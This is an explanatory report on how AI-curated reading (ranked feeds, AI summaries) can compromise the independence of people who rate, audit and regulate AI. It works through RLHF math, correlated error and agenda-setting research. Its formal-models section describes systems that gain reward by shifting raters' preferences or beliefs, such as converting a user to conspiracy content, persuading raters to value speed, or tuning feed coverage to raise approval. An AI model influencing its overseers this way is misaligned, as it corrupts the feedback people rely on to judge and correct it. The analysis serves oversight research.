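# Human oversight of AI when AI selects what the overseers read

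## What independence means for people who oversee AI

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people judge AI systems and that their judgements have consequences. People rate a chatbot's answers, audit the company that built it, write the rules it has to meet, and vote for the politicians behind those rules. These activities work as a check only to the extent that the AI systems have not shaped the views of the people judging them. AI now selects much of what those people read, through ranked social media feeds, the summaries above search results, and chatbots, so their independence is not guaranteed.

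Suppose a paid rater has to compare two chatbot answers about a bill that would require an outside audit before AI developers release a large model. Both answers are accurate, but Answer A opens with the harms an audit might catch and Answer B opens with the cost to small firms. The rater has spent the past week reading the For You feed on the social network X. PPC Land reported that a model based on the chatbot Grok ranks posts in that feed by how likely it predicts the user is to engage with them. Posts about what the bill would cost start-ups have done well there. The rater picks B and could give a sensible reason for it, but might have picked A after a week of reading different posts.

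If the two answers came from Grok, one company would be behind both the answers and the feed that could influence the raters. SpaceXAI publishes the For You algorithm on the same code page as its Grok models. This does not imply that the company intends to sway raters, but the problem exists regardless of intent.

An overseer is anyone whose judgement trains, checks, restricts or permits an AI system. Paid raters supply comparisons and scores. Ordinary users also supply ratings, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds the approvals users give when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps, asks permission to continue. Laboratory staff write the rating instructions and decide whether a model is fit for release. Auditors supply findings, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that they verify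 developers' safety and security claims with access to non-public information. Officials supply rules and enforcement, and voters choose who appoints the officials. "Human signal" means everything these people provide.

### From a rater's choice to a trained system

The choice of B matters because developers train on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used training method, a person sees two answers to the same question and picks one. Many such picks become the training data for a reward model, a second AI model that gives any answer a numerical score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual link between picks and scores, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

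P(B chosen over A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. The formula treats each pick as noisy evidence of an answer's underlying strength, and the developer looks for the scores that make the recorded picks most probable. If raters split evenly, the two scores are equal. If 55 in 100 choose B, B's score is 0.2 higher. The formula has no term for why raters chose B, so any effect of what they have read goes into the score along with every other influence on their choice.

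The developer then adjusts the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes. When the penalty is weak, small gaps in score have large effects. Suppose the penalty has a weight of 0.1 and the reference version gives A-type and B-type answers equally often. At the mathematical optimum, a score gap of 0.2 in favor of B-type answers multiplies their odds by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, so the trained chatbot gives them 88% of the time. Real training stops short of the optimum, and a real reward model pools ratings across many questions, so 88% is not a forecast, but the example shows that training can amplify a five-point lean among raters.

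*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes developers who train on a fixed set of comparisons from those who keep collecting new ones as the system changes. Continued collection can create a loop in which the system affects the people whose ratings then retrain it. Mitchell and colleagues describe one version, in which tired users approve an agent's plans too quickly and their approvals train the system to produce plans that are easy to skim.

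### Two channels of influence

AI can influence an overseer's judgement through a direct channel and an ambient one. In the direct channel, the fluency or confident tone of the output under judgement helps persuade the overseer. In the ambient channel, AI has selected the overseer's general reading, which has already affected their judgement when the task begins, as with the rater's week on X.

Law and research have mostly addressed the direct channel. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), requires that people who oversee high-risk systems stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) argues that a person who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine, and recommends that reviewers commit to a judgement first. That is sensible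 advice, but it would not help the rater. Even if the rater wrote down an opinion of the bill before seeing either answer, a week of reading the feed would already have shaped that opinion.

Auditors have the most developed rules on independence, but those rules also leave out the influence of what an auditor reads. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) defines independence of mind as a state that lets an auditor work "without being affected by influences that compromise professional judgment". That wording would cover a skewed selection of reading. But the threats GAO tells auditors to evaluate are financial interests, reviews of one's own earlier work, political or social convictions, close relationships, outside pressure, management roles and the audit body's place in government. Convictions are the closest match, but GAO's examples are preconceptions about a programme and biases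 that come from membership of, employment in or loyalty to a group or organisation. They don't include what an auditor reads. Brundage and colleagues take the same approach to AI auditing. They recommend that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company and that staff who move between auditor and developer observe a cooling-off period.

A single document can involve both channels. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI-written summaries to give auditors the substance of files too sensitive to share. If the audited company's own model wrote the summary, the auditor would depend on the system under audit for information about it. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, an essay on the blog Strange Loop Canon, makes a related point about AI models that audit other AI models. No one can bribe such an auditor, but whoever controls what it reads has comparable influence over it.

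### What a diet can change

A week of reading could have changed the rater's beliefs, so that they now think, for example, that a bill does not exempt small firms when it does. It could have changed salience, which is how readily an issue comes to mind and how important it seems. The rater would then know the same facts as a week ago but think of compliance costs first. Or it could have changed attitudes and values, so that the rater trusts regulators less, or cares more about cheap products and less about safety.

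The recorded choice is the same in each case, but the remedy differs. A fact sheet about the exemption would correct the belief. It would do little about salience, and might make it worse by mentioning small firms again. A changed value is not a factual error, and it is doubtful that an employer should try to change it back. Salience may be the greatest risk for auditors. Brundage and colleagues want them free to widen an inquiry as it goes on, and an auditor with that freedom will tend to look for the risks that come to mind.

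### Contamination and the comparison diet

Contamination is the part of an overseer's judgement that would differ if the same person had read a specified alternative, such as a chronological feed instead of a ranked one, or the original articles instead of an AI summary. The term has no definite meaning unless the alternative is specified, because no way of choosing what to read is neutral. Newspaper editors select stories, a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often, and a person who reads only original documents still has to find them somehow.

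Contamination can be positive or negative depending on the comparison. Suppose raters like the one above choose B 60% of the time after a week of the ranked feed, 55% after a week of a chronological feed, and 64% after a week of a business newspaper. Contamination is then plus 5 percentage points against the chronological feed and minus 4 against the newspaper, and both figures are correct. The comparison also needs a date, because companies change their feeds. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two announced changes to the For You feed in October 2026 alone.

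Because nobody can observe the same person after both reading diets, researchers assign people to diets at random and compare group averages. This gives the average contamination but not any one overseer's. An experiment can also underestimate contamination if the participants had already absorbed the message before it began. Another week of a familiar feed may change their views very little, even though the earlier months changed them a lot.

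Contamination can improve the rater's judgement, as when an AI summary corrects the rater's false belief that the bill has no exemption. The term refers to a difference between diets, whether or not that difference brings the overseer closer to the truth.

### Why independence matters when the AI is usually right

Even if AI-selected reading mostly makes people better informed, overseers need independence because their job is to catch the AI's mistakes. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), a philosophical argument for accepting a reliable AI's recommendations by default, still keeps a person in place to notice when the AI is mistaken or outside its domain. An overseer who has picked up the system's mistakes along with its knowledge cannot do that job. For example, suppose an AI summary gave a rater the wrong starting date for a law. If a chatbot's answer contains the same wrong date, the rater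 will mark it correct.

Ghanem, who writes about AI that builds and tests software, gives this a formula. Let b be the probability that the system errs on a given topic, and t the probability that the checker would miss an error there. The share of cases in which an error gets through is:

E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The first part is the product of the two average rates. The second part, the covariance, is positive when the system's errors and the checker's blind spots tend to fall on the same topics. Suppose a chatbot errs in 10% of its answers and an overseer, averaged over all topics, would miss 20% of errors. If the misses are spread evenly, 2% of answers contain an error that nobody catches. Now suppose the chatbot's errors all fall on one fifth of topics, where it is wrong half the time. The overseer learned about those topics from the same model and misses every error there, but would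 catch every error elsewhere. The average rates are still 10% and 20%, but the overseer catches none of the chatbot's errors, so 10% of answers now contain an uncaught error. Errors planted at random across topics would not expose the problem, since the overseer would miss 20% of them in both cases. Ghanem therefore proposes dividing the miss rate on the system's own errors by the miss rate on planted ones. The ratio is 1 for an independent checker and 5 in the second case.

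Ghanem takes seriously the objection that people share blind spots with one another too. In an experiment by the software researchers John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programs written independently by different people failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. But the case for human oversight requires only that people's errors overlap with the machine's less than another machine's would. Ghanem expects this to be true at first but less so with exposure, so a given person's independence from a given system should be measured.

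Contamination doesn't always reduce raters' independence. A feed that ranks posts by predicted clicks may push raters towards B while sharing none of the chatbot's factual errors, so they still catch wrong dates as well as before. Raters can also lose independence with very little contamination. One wrong date in a summary barely changes their judgements overall, but it stops them from catching the chatbot when it makes the same mistake.

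### Random and correlated error

Developers and pollsters usually compensate for unreliable judges by using more of them. Suppose 1,000 raters score an answer out of 100, and personal quirks typically push each score about 10 points up or down. The quirks mostly cancel, and the average is off by about 0.3 points. Now suppose a feed has also raised every rater's score by 3 points. This is correlated error, which pushes many overseers' judgments in the same direction. The average would be about 3 points too high, even with a million raters.

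Most real cases lie somewhere between. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses a standard result for k judges whose errors each have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with one another:

variance of the average = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

Adding judges to a panel reduces the error particular to each judge, but not the error they share. A panel of k judges whose errors correlate at ρ is worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. By Arbuzov's calculation, twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones. Even mild correlation matters when the panel is large. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand raters are worth about ten independent ones.

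Researchers have measured this loss of independence in panels of AI models that act as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine such judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, even though their average error correlation was only about 0.2. Human raters who share a feed may make more or less correlated errors than these models do. Personalised feeds could even push raters in opposite directions, so that they disagreed more while their average rating barely changed.

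### How studies report the size of a shift

Studies of attitudes often report shifts in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If answers on a 100-point scale have an SD of 25, a shift of 2.5 points is 0.1 SD. For a political attitude, 0.1 SD is small and 0.5 SD is large. Studies of choices use percentage points. A rise from 50% to 53% is 3 percentage points, which is easy to confuse with the equivalent 6% increase. As a rough conversion, a shift of 0.1 SD moves about 4 people in 100 from one side to the other if opinions follow a bell curve centred on the dividing line between A and B.

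An intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not the person received it. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people to switch to a chronological feed and 600 do. If those 600 move by 5 points and the other 400 do not move, the intention-to-treat effect is 3 points. This measure is useful for estimating what a policy would achieve, but it understates the feed's effect on people who use it.

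Persistence is the share of an initial shift that remains after a stated time. If a shift of 10 points shrinks to 4 after a month, its persistence at one month is 40%. For a voter, only the shift that remains on election day affects the vote. But a paid rater's judgement enters the training data on the day of the rating, and it still affects the reward model after the rater's own view has drifted back.

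## Formal models of feedback from people whom the system can influence

A developer who fits scores to raters' picks with the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that each rater already has a fixed preference and that each pick is a noisy measurement of it. That assumption fails if the system under training, or another system from the same company, can change the preference while the developer is measuring it. Formal models show what goes wrong in that case, and they distinguish between a system changing its raters and a system scoring higher because it changed them. The first can happen without the second, and either can matter for oversight.

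### Fixed preferences and noisy picks

The Bradley–Terry formula is the two-option case of a rule that economists call logit choice. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use this rule for people who choose from a feed. The more a person values an item, the more likely they are to pick it, but they sometimes pick something else. Their version lets the person's preferences change from one moment to the next. The same change to the Bradley–Terry formula gives:

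P(B chosen over A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_θ(A) − r_θ(B)))

Here θ is the rater's state of mind when choosing an answer, including their beliefs, values and whatever is salient to them. The standard method leaves θ out and fits one score per answer.

Suppose a developer's raters fall into two groups of equal size. The first group splits evenly between answers A and B. The second group has spent a week on a feed full of stories about compliance costs, and 60% of its members pick B. The score gap between the answers is 0 for the first group and about 0.4 for the second. When the groups are pooled, 55% of raters pick B, so the formula gives a gap of 0.2, which is not the correct gap for either group.

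### Raters who are mistaken about what the system did

Even a rater with fixed values can give misleading feedback, because people rate what they believe happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The raters, who watched video, sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of the ball. They gave it positive feedback, which rewarded the wrong behaviour.

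Lang and Forré describe behaviour as a set of features, each present to some degree, and assume that the rater attaches a fixed value to each feature. This gives two sums:

true value = sum over features of (actual strength × value to the rater)

rating = sum over features of (strength the rater believes × value to the rater)

In one example, a code reviewer misses a security vulnerability. Suppose the reviewer values working code at +4 and a vulnerability at −10, and rates three working programs. The first has no vulnerability and gets +4. The second has one that the reviewer notices, so it gets −6. The third has one that the reviewer misses, so it gets +4. A developer who knows what the programs contain but ignores what the reviewer believed sees ratings of −6 and +4 for the same kind of program. The best fit is their average, −1, which implies that a vulnerability lowers a program's value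 by only 5 points. A developer who also knows what the reviewer believed can recover the correct figure of −10.

Knowing the reviewer's beliefs is not always enough to infer what the reviewer values. Without the second program, the reviewer would never have noticed a vulnerability, and the ratings would fit equally well whether the reviewer hated vulnerabilities or liked them. Lang and Forré use the term "ambiguity" for what the feedback leaves undetermined. They prove that the ambiguity disappears if the features raters believe they see vary enough across the examples to reconstruct every combination of features that can really occur. Raters can therefore misread many examples, as long as they sometimes notice each kind of problem that matters.

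In practice, a developer does not know exactly which features a rater has in mind. Lang and Forré address this with "belief model covering". A developer's model of the rater covers the true one if it can reproduce every pairing of real values and resulting feedback that the true model allows. If the covering model also leaves no ambiguity, the developer can work out the rater's values without knowing the true model. But a covering model is more permissive, so it leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true model, and removing that ambiguity often requires more varied feedback.

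The paper suggests building a model of raters' beliefs from the internal representations of a large AI model. To imitate a rater's limited understanding, a developer could prompt the AI model to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. The paper does not test this proposal with experiments. Errors in how the AI model represents people's beliefs would also carry over into the estimate of their values.

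The approach works well for false beliefs. If a developer knows that raters wrongly think a bill has no exemption for small firms, the developer can interpret their choices accordingly. Salience is harder to handle because a rating depends on how much of a feature the rater perceives in an answer, multiplied by how much the rater cares about it. A rater who perceives twice as much compliance cost therefore gives the same rating as one who cares twice as much about the cost, and the developer cannot tell from the ratings alone which of the two a feed has changed. The model also doesn't allow for changes in the rater's values.

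### Preferences that the system can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that people's values are fixed. In its framework, a person has a different reward function in each state of mind, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. The developer then has to decide which of these reward functions to use to judge the system.

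Their main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories and scores the first one the system shows him at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100.

Suppose the developer scores each moment by the preferences Bob has at that moment. The total is 0 after two exposures and +100 after three, so a system that plans three or more steps ahead does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on long-run engagement have roughly this objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. More generally, they prove that when a person has two possible states, a system that plans far enough ahead will gain by changing the person's state if the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it.

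Counting only Bob's final preferences makes the problem worse. Once converted, Bob approves even of the first exposure, so even a system that plans only one step ahead gains by converting him. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

If Bob starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories, a system that uses his initial preferences leaves him alone. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories and draws him back if he later loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because a person whom the system has kept in one state will repeat the preferences that go with it. A reward model has a similar weakness if its raters made their choices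 before a harm became known, because it keeps applying their old priorities after they have changed their minds for good reason.

A system that serves a person's initial preferences may still change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he loses 10 points per step by the preferences he has as a poet.

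Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious allows a system to act only if every version of the person would be at least as happy with the result as with no system at all. The two versions of Bob disagree about conspiracy theories, so under this objective the system can do nothing. These toy cases show that the failures are possible but not how common they are.

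Under the paper's definition, a system influences a person if the person's reward function develops differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing. The system has an incentive to influence people if every policy that is optimal for its objective has this effect. A feed always has to show something, so the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues uses a feed of randomly chosen items to approximate doing nothing.

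### Rigging a learning process

*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong et al., 2020) analyses when a system can steer the process by which it learns its goal. The paper defines a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible reward functions based on everything the system has observed so far. The process is riggable if the system's behaviour can change the reward function it should expect to end up with. For example, suppose a chatbot can choose which of two managers to consult about its goal, and one of them always asks for speed. The chatbot can then make speed its goal by consulting that manager.

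A riggable process can lead a system to prefer behaviour that is worse by every standard under consideration. Suppose a chatbot is scored on whichever quality it learns that its raters want. If it asks them neutral questions, it learns that they want accuracy. Its work is then worth 5 points for accuracy and 9 for speed, so it scores 5. If it spends some effort persuading them to want speed, its work is worth only 4 for accuracy and 8 for speed, but it scores 8.

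Armstrong and co-authors also define a stricter condition. A process is uninfluenceable if the system can discover the facts that settle what its goal should be but cannot change them. Suppose a manager is equally likely to want speed or accuracy, and the chatbot can either ask the manager or toss a coin to choose its goal. The expected goal is the same both ways, so the process is not riggable. But it is influenceable, because tossing the coin creates a goal instead of discovering what the manager wants. Feedback from people who read a company's feed is unlikely to meet the stricter condition, because the feed helps form the opinions that the company then records.

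### Tracing an incentive through a causal diagram

Causal influence diagrams, which Tom Everitt and co-authors have used to study AI incentives, help show where a system could gain by changing a rater's beliefs. In these diagrams, an arrow runs from each variable to any variable it directly affects. If a path of arrows leads from the system's action to the rater's beliefs, and from there to the system's reward, the system may have an incentive to change those beliefs. Whether it does, and how strong the incentive is, depends on the probabilities and reward values in the model.

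When a chatbot keeps training on ratings from its own users, its answers can affect its reward by changing what those users believe and therefore how they rate it.

If the developer collects ratings once and then trains against a fixed reward model, nothing the chatbot writes during training can change those ratings. But the chatbot can still learn to be persuasive. If a confident tone persuaded the original raters to give higher ratings, the reward model gives confident answers high scores, and the chatbot learns to sound confident.

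A feed trained only on clicks may change people's ratings of the company's chatbot, but no path leads from those ratings to the feed's objective, so training does not reward the feed for changing them. Tuning the feed to also raise approval of the company's products would create such a path. Some training designs aim to remove these paths, but that would not stop a click-trained feed from affecting ratings by accident.

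### A two-period example

Suppose a company runs a feed and a chatbot. In the first week, the company chooses how many of every 100 feed items cover one harm, such as chatbots giving dangerous medical advice. In the second week, users say whether they approve of the chatbot. The chatbot stays the same throughout, and every feed item is accurate.

Suppose a user whose feed carries n stories about the harm per 100 items has a 0.1 + 0.05n chance of thinking of the harm when giving a verdict. Users approve 50% of the time if they think of it and 90% of the time if they don't. Stories about the harm also attract slightly more clicks than the items they replace. The comparison feed is chronological and carries six such stories per 100 items. The numbers are illustrative.

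| Feed | Items on the harm, per 100 | Users who think of the harm | Clicks per 100 items | Approval | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light coverage | 2 | 20% | 30 | 82% | +8 points |
| Chronological | 6 | 40% | 31 | 74% | 0 |
| Heavy coverage | 10 | 60% | 32 | 66% | −8 points |

Moving from heavy to light coverage loses the company 2 clicks and gains it 16 points of approval. If the company cares about both, it does better with light coverage when a point of approval is worth more to it than an eighth of a click. At half a click per point, for example, light coverage is worth 71 in total and heavy coverage 65. The switch raises approval even though the company hasn't improved the chatbot or published anything false.

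The effect also affects training. Suppose the developer treats each verdict as a choice between the chatbot and a fixed alternative, and applies the Bradley–Terry formula. The chatbot's score is then about 0.47 higher after light coverage than after the chronological feed, even though its answers are the same.

Using verdicts from before the first week would remove the incentive to reduce coverage to gain approval. But if the chatbot became more dangerous during that week, the earlier verdicts would not reflect the change. Relying on Bob's initial preferences has the same weakness.

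### Contamination without an incentive

Now suppose the company ranks the feed by clicks alone. The feed then carries heavy coverage, and approval falls to 66%. Contamination is as large as before, but it is against the company's interests, and nobody has tried to influence the verdicts.

If users found stories about the harm dull, ranking by clicks would instead produce light coverage and 82% approval. A company that suppressed the stories on purpose would get the same result, and anyone relying on the approval figures would make an error of the same size. To tell the two cases apart, an auditor would need to see how the company had trained and tuned the feed, not just the feed and the approval figures.

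In simulations, a recommender can shift users' preferences without planning to. In the 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues created artificial users whose preferences drifted towards whatever they expected to find most engaging in their feed. One recommender maximised engagement one step ahead, while another planned over a longer period. The researchers scored the items users picked against the users' preferences at the time, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under a random feed.

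| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Original preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |

The recommender that planned ahead produced the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that had slightly negative value by their original preferences. The one-step recommender could not plan to change users' preferences, but it still shifted them in the same direction by a smaller amount. The sizes of these effects do not carry over to real feeds, because the researchers designed the simulation so that a recommender would gain by shifting preferences, and they took the rule for how preferences change from an economic theory.

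Personal assistants could have the opposite side effect of holding people's views in place. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models an assistant that keeps a running estimate of its user's values. At each step, the estimate moves part of the way towards the user's current values, and the assistant's influence moves those values part of the way back towards the estimate.

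Suppose a user learns of a new harm and moves by 1 unit on some scale of concern, while the assistant's estimate of that concern stays at 0. If the estimate closes 10% of the gap at each step and the user closes 20%, they meet at one third, so the assistant has undone two thirds of the user's change of mind. The full model also includes social influence and learning from the environment, which could pull the user forward again. Tomašev and colleagues assume the backward pull, so their model shows what would follow from it, but not that real assistants exert it. In this model, too, the assistant changes the user because it acts on an out-of-date picture of them, not because it has a goal of changing them.

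In the same model, people use an assistant more when its estimate matches their own values. A user and an assistant that agree can therefore both fail to adjust to changed circumstances, and the user would see no reason to stop relying on the assistant. An overseer in that position might report being very satisfied with a system that needed more scrutiny.

### The case for governing influence

If systems influence people even when nobody intends it, trying to eliminate influence may be the wrong aim. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They draw on research in psychology and economics finding that people often form preferences as they choose. For example, people judge a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. On this view, asking raters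 for their opinion already affects it, so there is no uninfluenced preference for the developer to recover.

They also object to treating the way a person would develop without the system as the ideal. Some people's preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, and a system that left those preferences alone would not serve those people well. Few would call it a failure when teachers and therapists change what people want.

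Kanwal and Tran therefore propose to let systems influence people within limits. Their five limits, which they call meta-preferences, can be put as follows:

- The system should not increase conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper values.
- The person should still endorse what happened when they look back on it.
- Changes in preferences should stay within a total budget and a speed limit, measured against a baseline.
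- The system should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When the system is unsure what a person wants, it should keep their options open.

These limits would rule out some clear abuses, but they handle the two-period example poorly. Every story in the light-coverage feed is true, and users need not hold any false belief about the harm, so the limit on factual error may not apply. Users who look back on the week may well endorse the feed, because the harm rarely comes to mind. The test of endorsement in hindsight also relies on the person's final preferences, so Bob's conversion would pass it too.

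The remaining option is the budget for change. A limit of 5 points from the chronological feed would rule out both light and heavy coverage, while a limit of 10 would allow both. If the baseline were light coverage instead, the chronological feed itself would use up 8 points. Kanwal and Tran leave open the baseline, the size of the budget and how to measure change, and accept that people will need further value judgements to decide which changes are improvements.

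An account of legitimate influence also has to treat overseers differently from other users. A person who asks an assistant to help them care more about exercise has agreed to the change and is the main person it affects. When a company's feed makes its raters think less often about the company's failures, it harms other people who were relying on the raters to notice those failures, so the raters' consent isn't enough to make the influence legitimate. The company also can't reasonably set the baseline and the budget itself, because it would then be deciding how much it may influence the people who judge it.

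## Research on news coverage and what the public thinks important

In the example of the company with a feed and a chatbot, each extra story about a harm made users 5 percentage points more likely to think of it when they gave their verdict. That number was invented, but communication researchers have studied the underlying effect for more than fifty years. They use the term agenda-setting for the effect of media coverage on which issues people think important. Coverage can make an issue more salient without changing any belief. The classic studies deal with newspapers, television and national politics, and none involved judging an AI system.

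### The 1968 study

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named the effect in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, regardless of what politicians were saying. They ranked five main issues, including foreign policy, law and order, and civil rights, by how many voters named each one, and then by how much coverage each got in the newspapers, magazines and television news that reached the town. The two rankings matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of about 0.97 for the most prominent stories.

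A match like this can't show that coverage caused the concern. Editors may have picked stories they expected their audience to care about, or the Vietnam War and unrest at home may have driven both the coverage and the concern. McCombs and Shaw also pooled the voters' answers, so the correlation is across five issues rather than 100 people and can't show whether the voters who read most about an issue were the ones who worried about it.

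A later case from Texas makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to real events. *Agenda-Setting Research*, by Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, describes work by the communication researcher Salma Ghanem on the years 1992 to 1994. The share of Texans who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third while the crime rate was falling. Concern about crime correlated with newspaper coverage at 0.70, and slightly more strongly with stories that presented crime as a threat to ordinary people. Politicians could still have driven both the coverage and the concern.

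### How much the result depends on the method

Wayne Wanta and Salma Ghanem pooled earlier studies in a 2007 meta-analysis, *Effects of Agenda-Setting*, and found an average correlation of 0.53 between news coverage and what the public thinks important. That is high for communication research, where the average effect is 0.21 according to *Sixty years of quantitative communication research summarized*, a review of 149 meta-analyses. But the comparison makes agenda-setting look stronger than it is, because many agenda-setting studies correlate whole lists of issues using answers averaged over many people, which removes most of the noise in individual answers.

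In *A Matter of Perspective*, Geiß (2022) analysed one set of German data in 20 ways, combining five study designs with four ways of estimating how much each person had seen about an issue. The data cover the national elections of 2009, 2013 and 2017, with about 21,500 interviews and 24,500 news stories sorted into 23 issues. In all 20 analyses, more coverage of an issue went with more concern about it.

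To compare the sizes, Geiß took an issue that 10% of people name as the country's most important problem and calculated what would happen if the average person saw ten more stories about it.

| What the analysis compares | Rise in people naming the issue | Variation that coverage explains |
|---|---|---|
| Issues, over a whole campaign | 10–17 points | 24–28% |
| Issues, day by day | 1–2 points | 0.3–1% |
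| Individuals with one another | 5–9 points | 2–3% |
| Change between two interviews, averaged by issue | 3–4 points | 9–12% |
| Change between two interviews, person by person | 2–5 points | 0.4–0.9% |

The first row uses the same kind of comparison as the Chapel Hill study. Of the five rows, the last gives the best evidence about cause because it follows the same people over time, so someone who has always worried about crime and always read crime news can't produce a change between interviews. In that row, each extra story adds between 0.2 and 0.5 points, far less than the 5 points in the feed example. But the two measures aren't equivalent, because calling something the most important problem in Germany is a much stricter test than thinking of it when asked about a chatbot.

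Coverage explains under 1% of the variation in how individuals change. However, individual answers are noisy, and Geiß points out that small effects can add up to a large one across a population if they mostly run in the same direction, as correlated errors do.

### Experiments with altered newscasts

To establish cause, researchers have to control what people see. In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch the evening news on four consecutive days. Participants believed they were watching recordings of the previous night's broadcast, but the researchers had cut some stories and added other real stories from an archive. Participants rated the importance of eight national problems the day before the first broadcast and again the day after the last.

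In the first experiment, 13 people saw four stories about weaknesses in US defence, totalling 18 minutes, while 15 others saw no defence stories. Defence rose from sixth to second place in importance among those who saw the stories and stayed where it was among those who didn't. After adjustment for starting ratings, the two groups differed by about 1.7 points on an importance scale from 4 to 20. In the second experiment, which had 44 participants, defence rose from sixth to fourth for one group and pollution from fifth to second for another. A third group saw eight stories about inflation, but its view of inflation's importance did not change, probably because it had already rated inflation at 18.5 out of 20.

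The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size, because the samples are very small and the researchers assigned whole viewing sessions, rather than individuals, to each version of the news. In the first experiment, the two versions also ran at different times of day.

### A randomised trial with working news outlets

People who watch television in a university office might respond differently from people at home. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, avoided this problem by persuading news outlets to publish stories in randomly chosen weeks. They recruited 48 outlets, most of them small, and used 33 in the main trial. In each of 35 experiments, two to five outlets agreed to write about a subject within one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks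 that they expected to have similar news, then randomly chose one for the stories to run in.

On the first day, the number of Twitter posts about the policy area rose by 19.4%, or about 4,400 posts. Over the week, the stories produced about 13,200 extra posts, equal to 62.7% of a normal day's volume or about 10% of a normal week's. The number of different authors also rose by 24% on the first day, so the increase did not come only from people who already posted a lot. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally.

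The mix of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points toward the views in the articles. King and colleagues note that this doesn't necessarily mean anyone was persuaded, because people who already agreed may have spoken up.

The trial is much stronger evidence of causation than any correlation between lists, but it measured what people posted about, not quite the same as what they thought important. Posts still matter to oversight if officials use them to judge what the public wants. The trial used only ordinary articles from small outlets, and the researchers mostly chose quiet weeks, so a major story could have a larger effect. Later field experiments with X's ranked feed and with Fox News viewers who switched to CNN found that changing the source of people's news can also change their priorities.

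### How coverage makes an issue seem important

One explanation is accessibility, the ease with which something comes to mind. A story about defence activates the idea of defence in the viewer's memory, along with ideas linked to it. Repeated stories keep the idea active. When someone then asks which problems matter most, the viewer relies on what comes to mind first, which is defence, instead of reviewing every problem facing the country.

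News coverage can influence viewers' ratings without the viewers having learned anything from it. Iyengar and colleagues found that people who remembered more of the inserted stories had not changed their ratings more than people who remembered less. If the same is true of overseers, a quiz on what they had read would be a poor way to measure how much it had influenced them.

Readers may also infer a story's importance from its coverage, reasoning that editors would not put it on the front page unless it mattered. The communication researchers Raymond Pingree and Elizabeth Stoycheff call this cueing. Unlike accessibility, cueing involves a belief, which is only as reliable as the editors' judgement. A reader who knows that a feed ranks posts by predicted engagement has little reason to treat a post's position as a sign of importance. But knowing this would not stop the post from coming to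 mind later.

What stories say about an issue also affects how important readers think it is. Weaver and colleagues describe a study of the 1990 German election in which readers of the tabloid *Bild* came to see the former East Germany's problems as less important even as coverage of them increased. Almost all of *Bild*'s stories early in the campaign had been optimistic. Counting stories about AI failures would therefore be a poor measure of a feed's effect if most of the stories reported that the company had fixed the problem.

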